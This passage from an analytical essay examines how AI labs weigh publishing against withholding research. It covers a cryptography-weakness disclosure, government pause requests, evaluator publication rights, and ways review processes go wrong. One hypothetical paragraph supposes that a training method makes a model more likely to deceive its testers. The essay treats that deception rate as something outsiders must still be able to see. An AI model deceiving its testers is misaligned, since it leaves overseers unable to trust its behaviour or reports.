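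Anthropic has come closest to describing a review of acceleration itself. When readers of its 2023 statement asked how it decided what to publish, an employee replied that the company treated no research area as automatically safe, weighed the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and had a formal procedure for difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to detail what the company considered safe to publish. That is understandable, but without those details outsiders can't check whether the company applies the test consistently.

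The clearest recent decision to withhold research for safety reasons concerns misuse. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies restricted access to the findings, did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and consulted the US government on what to disclose and when.

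Announcing that the encryption weaknesses existed was reasonable because people who know about them can switch to newer standards that don't share them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. By contrast, announcing that a cheaper training method exists would mostly help other labs look for it.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the US government also asked the labs to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei couldn't establish whether every lab had complied. A day later, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, may also require security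 clearances for such research and a first look at the findings.

The joint statement cites a common argument against measures like these, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies can accept this and still keep their methods private, because a delay helps if people use it to change their encryption. But delaying a finding that only accelerates AI helps only if v is negative.

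### When one passage reveals a danger and a trade secret

A lab may have both a commercial and a safety reason to withhold the same passage, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which one decided it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes a dispute over this. In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets.

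The worry may be genuine. Evaluators working inside one lab could take what they learn to another, which would speed up the rival as well as cost the first lab money. One measure under discussion was a ban on working inside two labs at once. But someone with knowledge of earlier reviews said that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

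Suppose an evaluator finds that a new training method makes a model more likely to deceive its testers. The evaluator could report how often the model deceives people, and in what circumstances, without explaining how the method works. If the lab also wants to remove the deception rate, it can't easily justify that by a fear of speeding up AI progress. Someone outside the lab should make the cuts, or at least read the full text and confirm that each cut protects the method.

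### How the process goes wrong

Some organisations mention their uncertainty only when it suits them. A company might say "nobody knows whether acceleration is good" to justify withholding a benchmark on which its model does badly, then publish a training method that will attract staff. Reviewers can spot this in the record, because each decision implies a range for p. On the figures above, withholding the benchmark makes sense only if p is below 0.09, and publishing the training method only if p is above 0.51. A company that judges papers by expected value can't justify both decisions with the same p. It may have a good reason to use different values, but it should have recorded that reason at the time.

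Treating "sign unknown" as "no effect" is harder to spot, because the final decision may look reasonable. The usual clue is a record that describes the speed-up and then never mentions it again. A good test is to ask the reviewers what they would do if p turned out to be 0.1, which would make the training method worth about −30. Reviewers who had set acceleration aside only because they couldn't judge it would change their minds, while those who had given it no weight would still publish.

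A benefit listed as direct may depend on acceleration, as most of the claimed benefits of the training method did. If the reviewers had counted those benefits, valued at 9, as direct, publishing would have been worth 8 at p = 0.5 instead of −1. The words "sooner", "faster" and "cheaper" in a list of benefits are signs of possible dependence on acceleration. For each item, the reviewers can ask whether people would still benefit if the next generation of AI arrived on the same date. With the training method, universities could still afford more experiments, but customers would not get better products early.

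You can recognize a delay without an end date by review dates that pass with no new entry, or by the same reason copied from one review to the next. In the example, other labs match the saving after about a year, and by then a paper that is still waiting has lost most of its value, whether faster progress is good or bad. DeepMind's six-month embargo has an end date, so it is better in this one respect than a promise to publish when it is safe.

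Reviewers may also benefit from the decision. The Partnership on AI points out that incentives can favor publishing, because a company can gain market power by releasing software that others come to depend on, or withholding, because nervous reviewers may find it safer to say no. One sign of bias is that a reviewer's decisions keep matching their interests, as when a lab holds back papers that make its products look bad. One check is to ask the reviewer what they would advise if a rival had written the paper.

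Moving the decision outside the company doesn't always remove the problem. If the NSA sees new cryptographic findings first, it will be judging weaknesses that its own codebreakers might want to use. In this case it publicly urged people to change their encryption, but it might be less eager to do so if nobody else had found the weakness.
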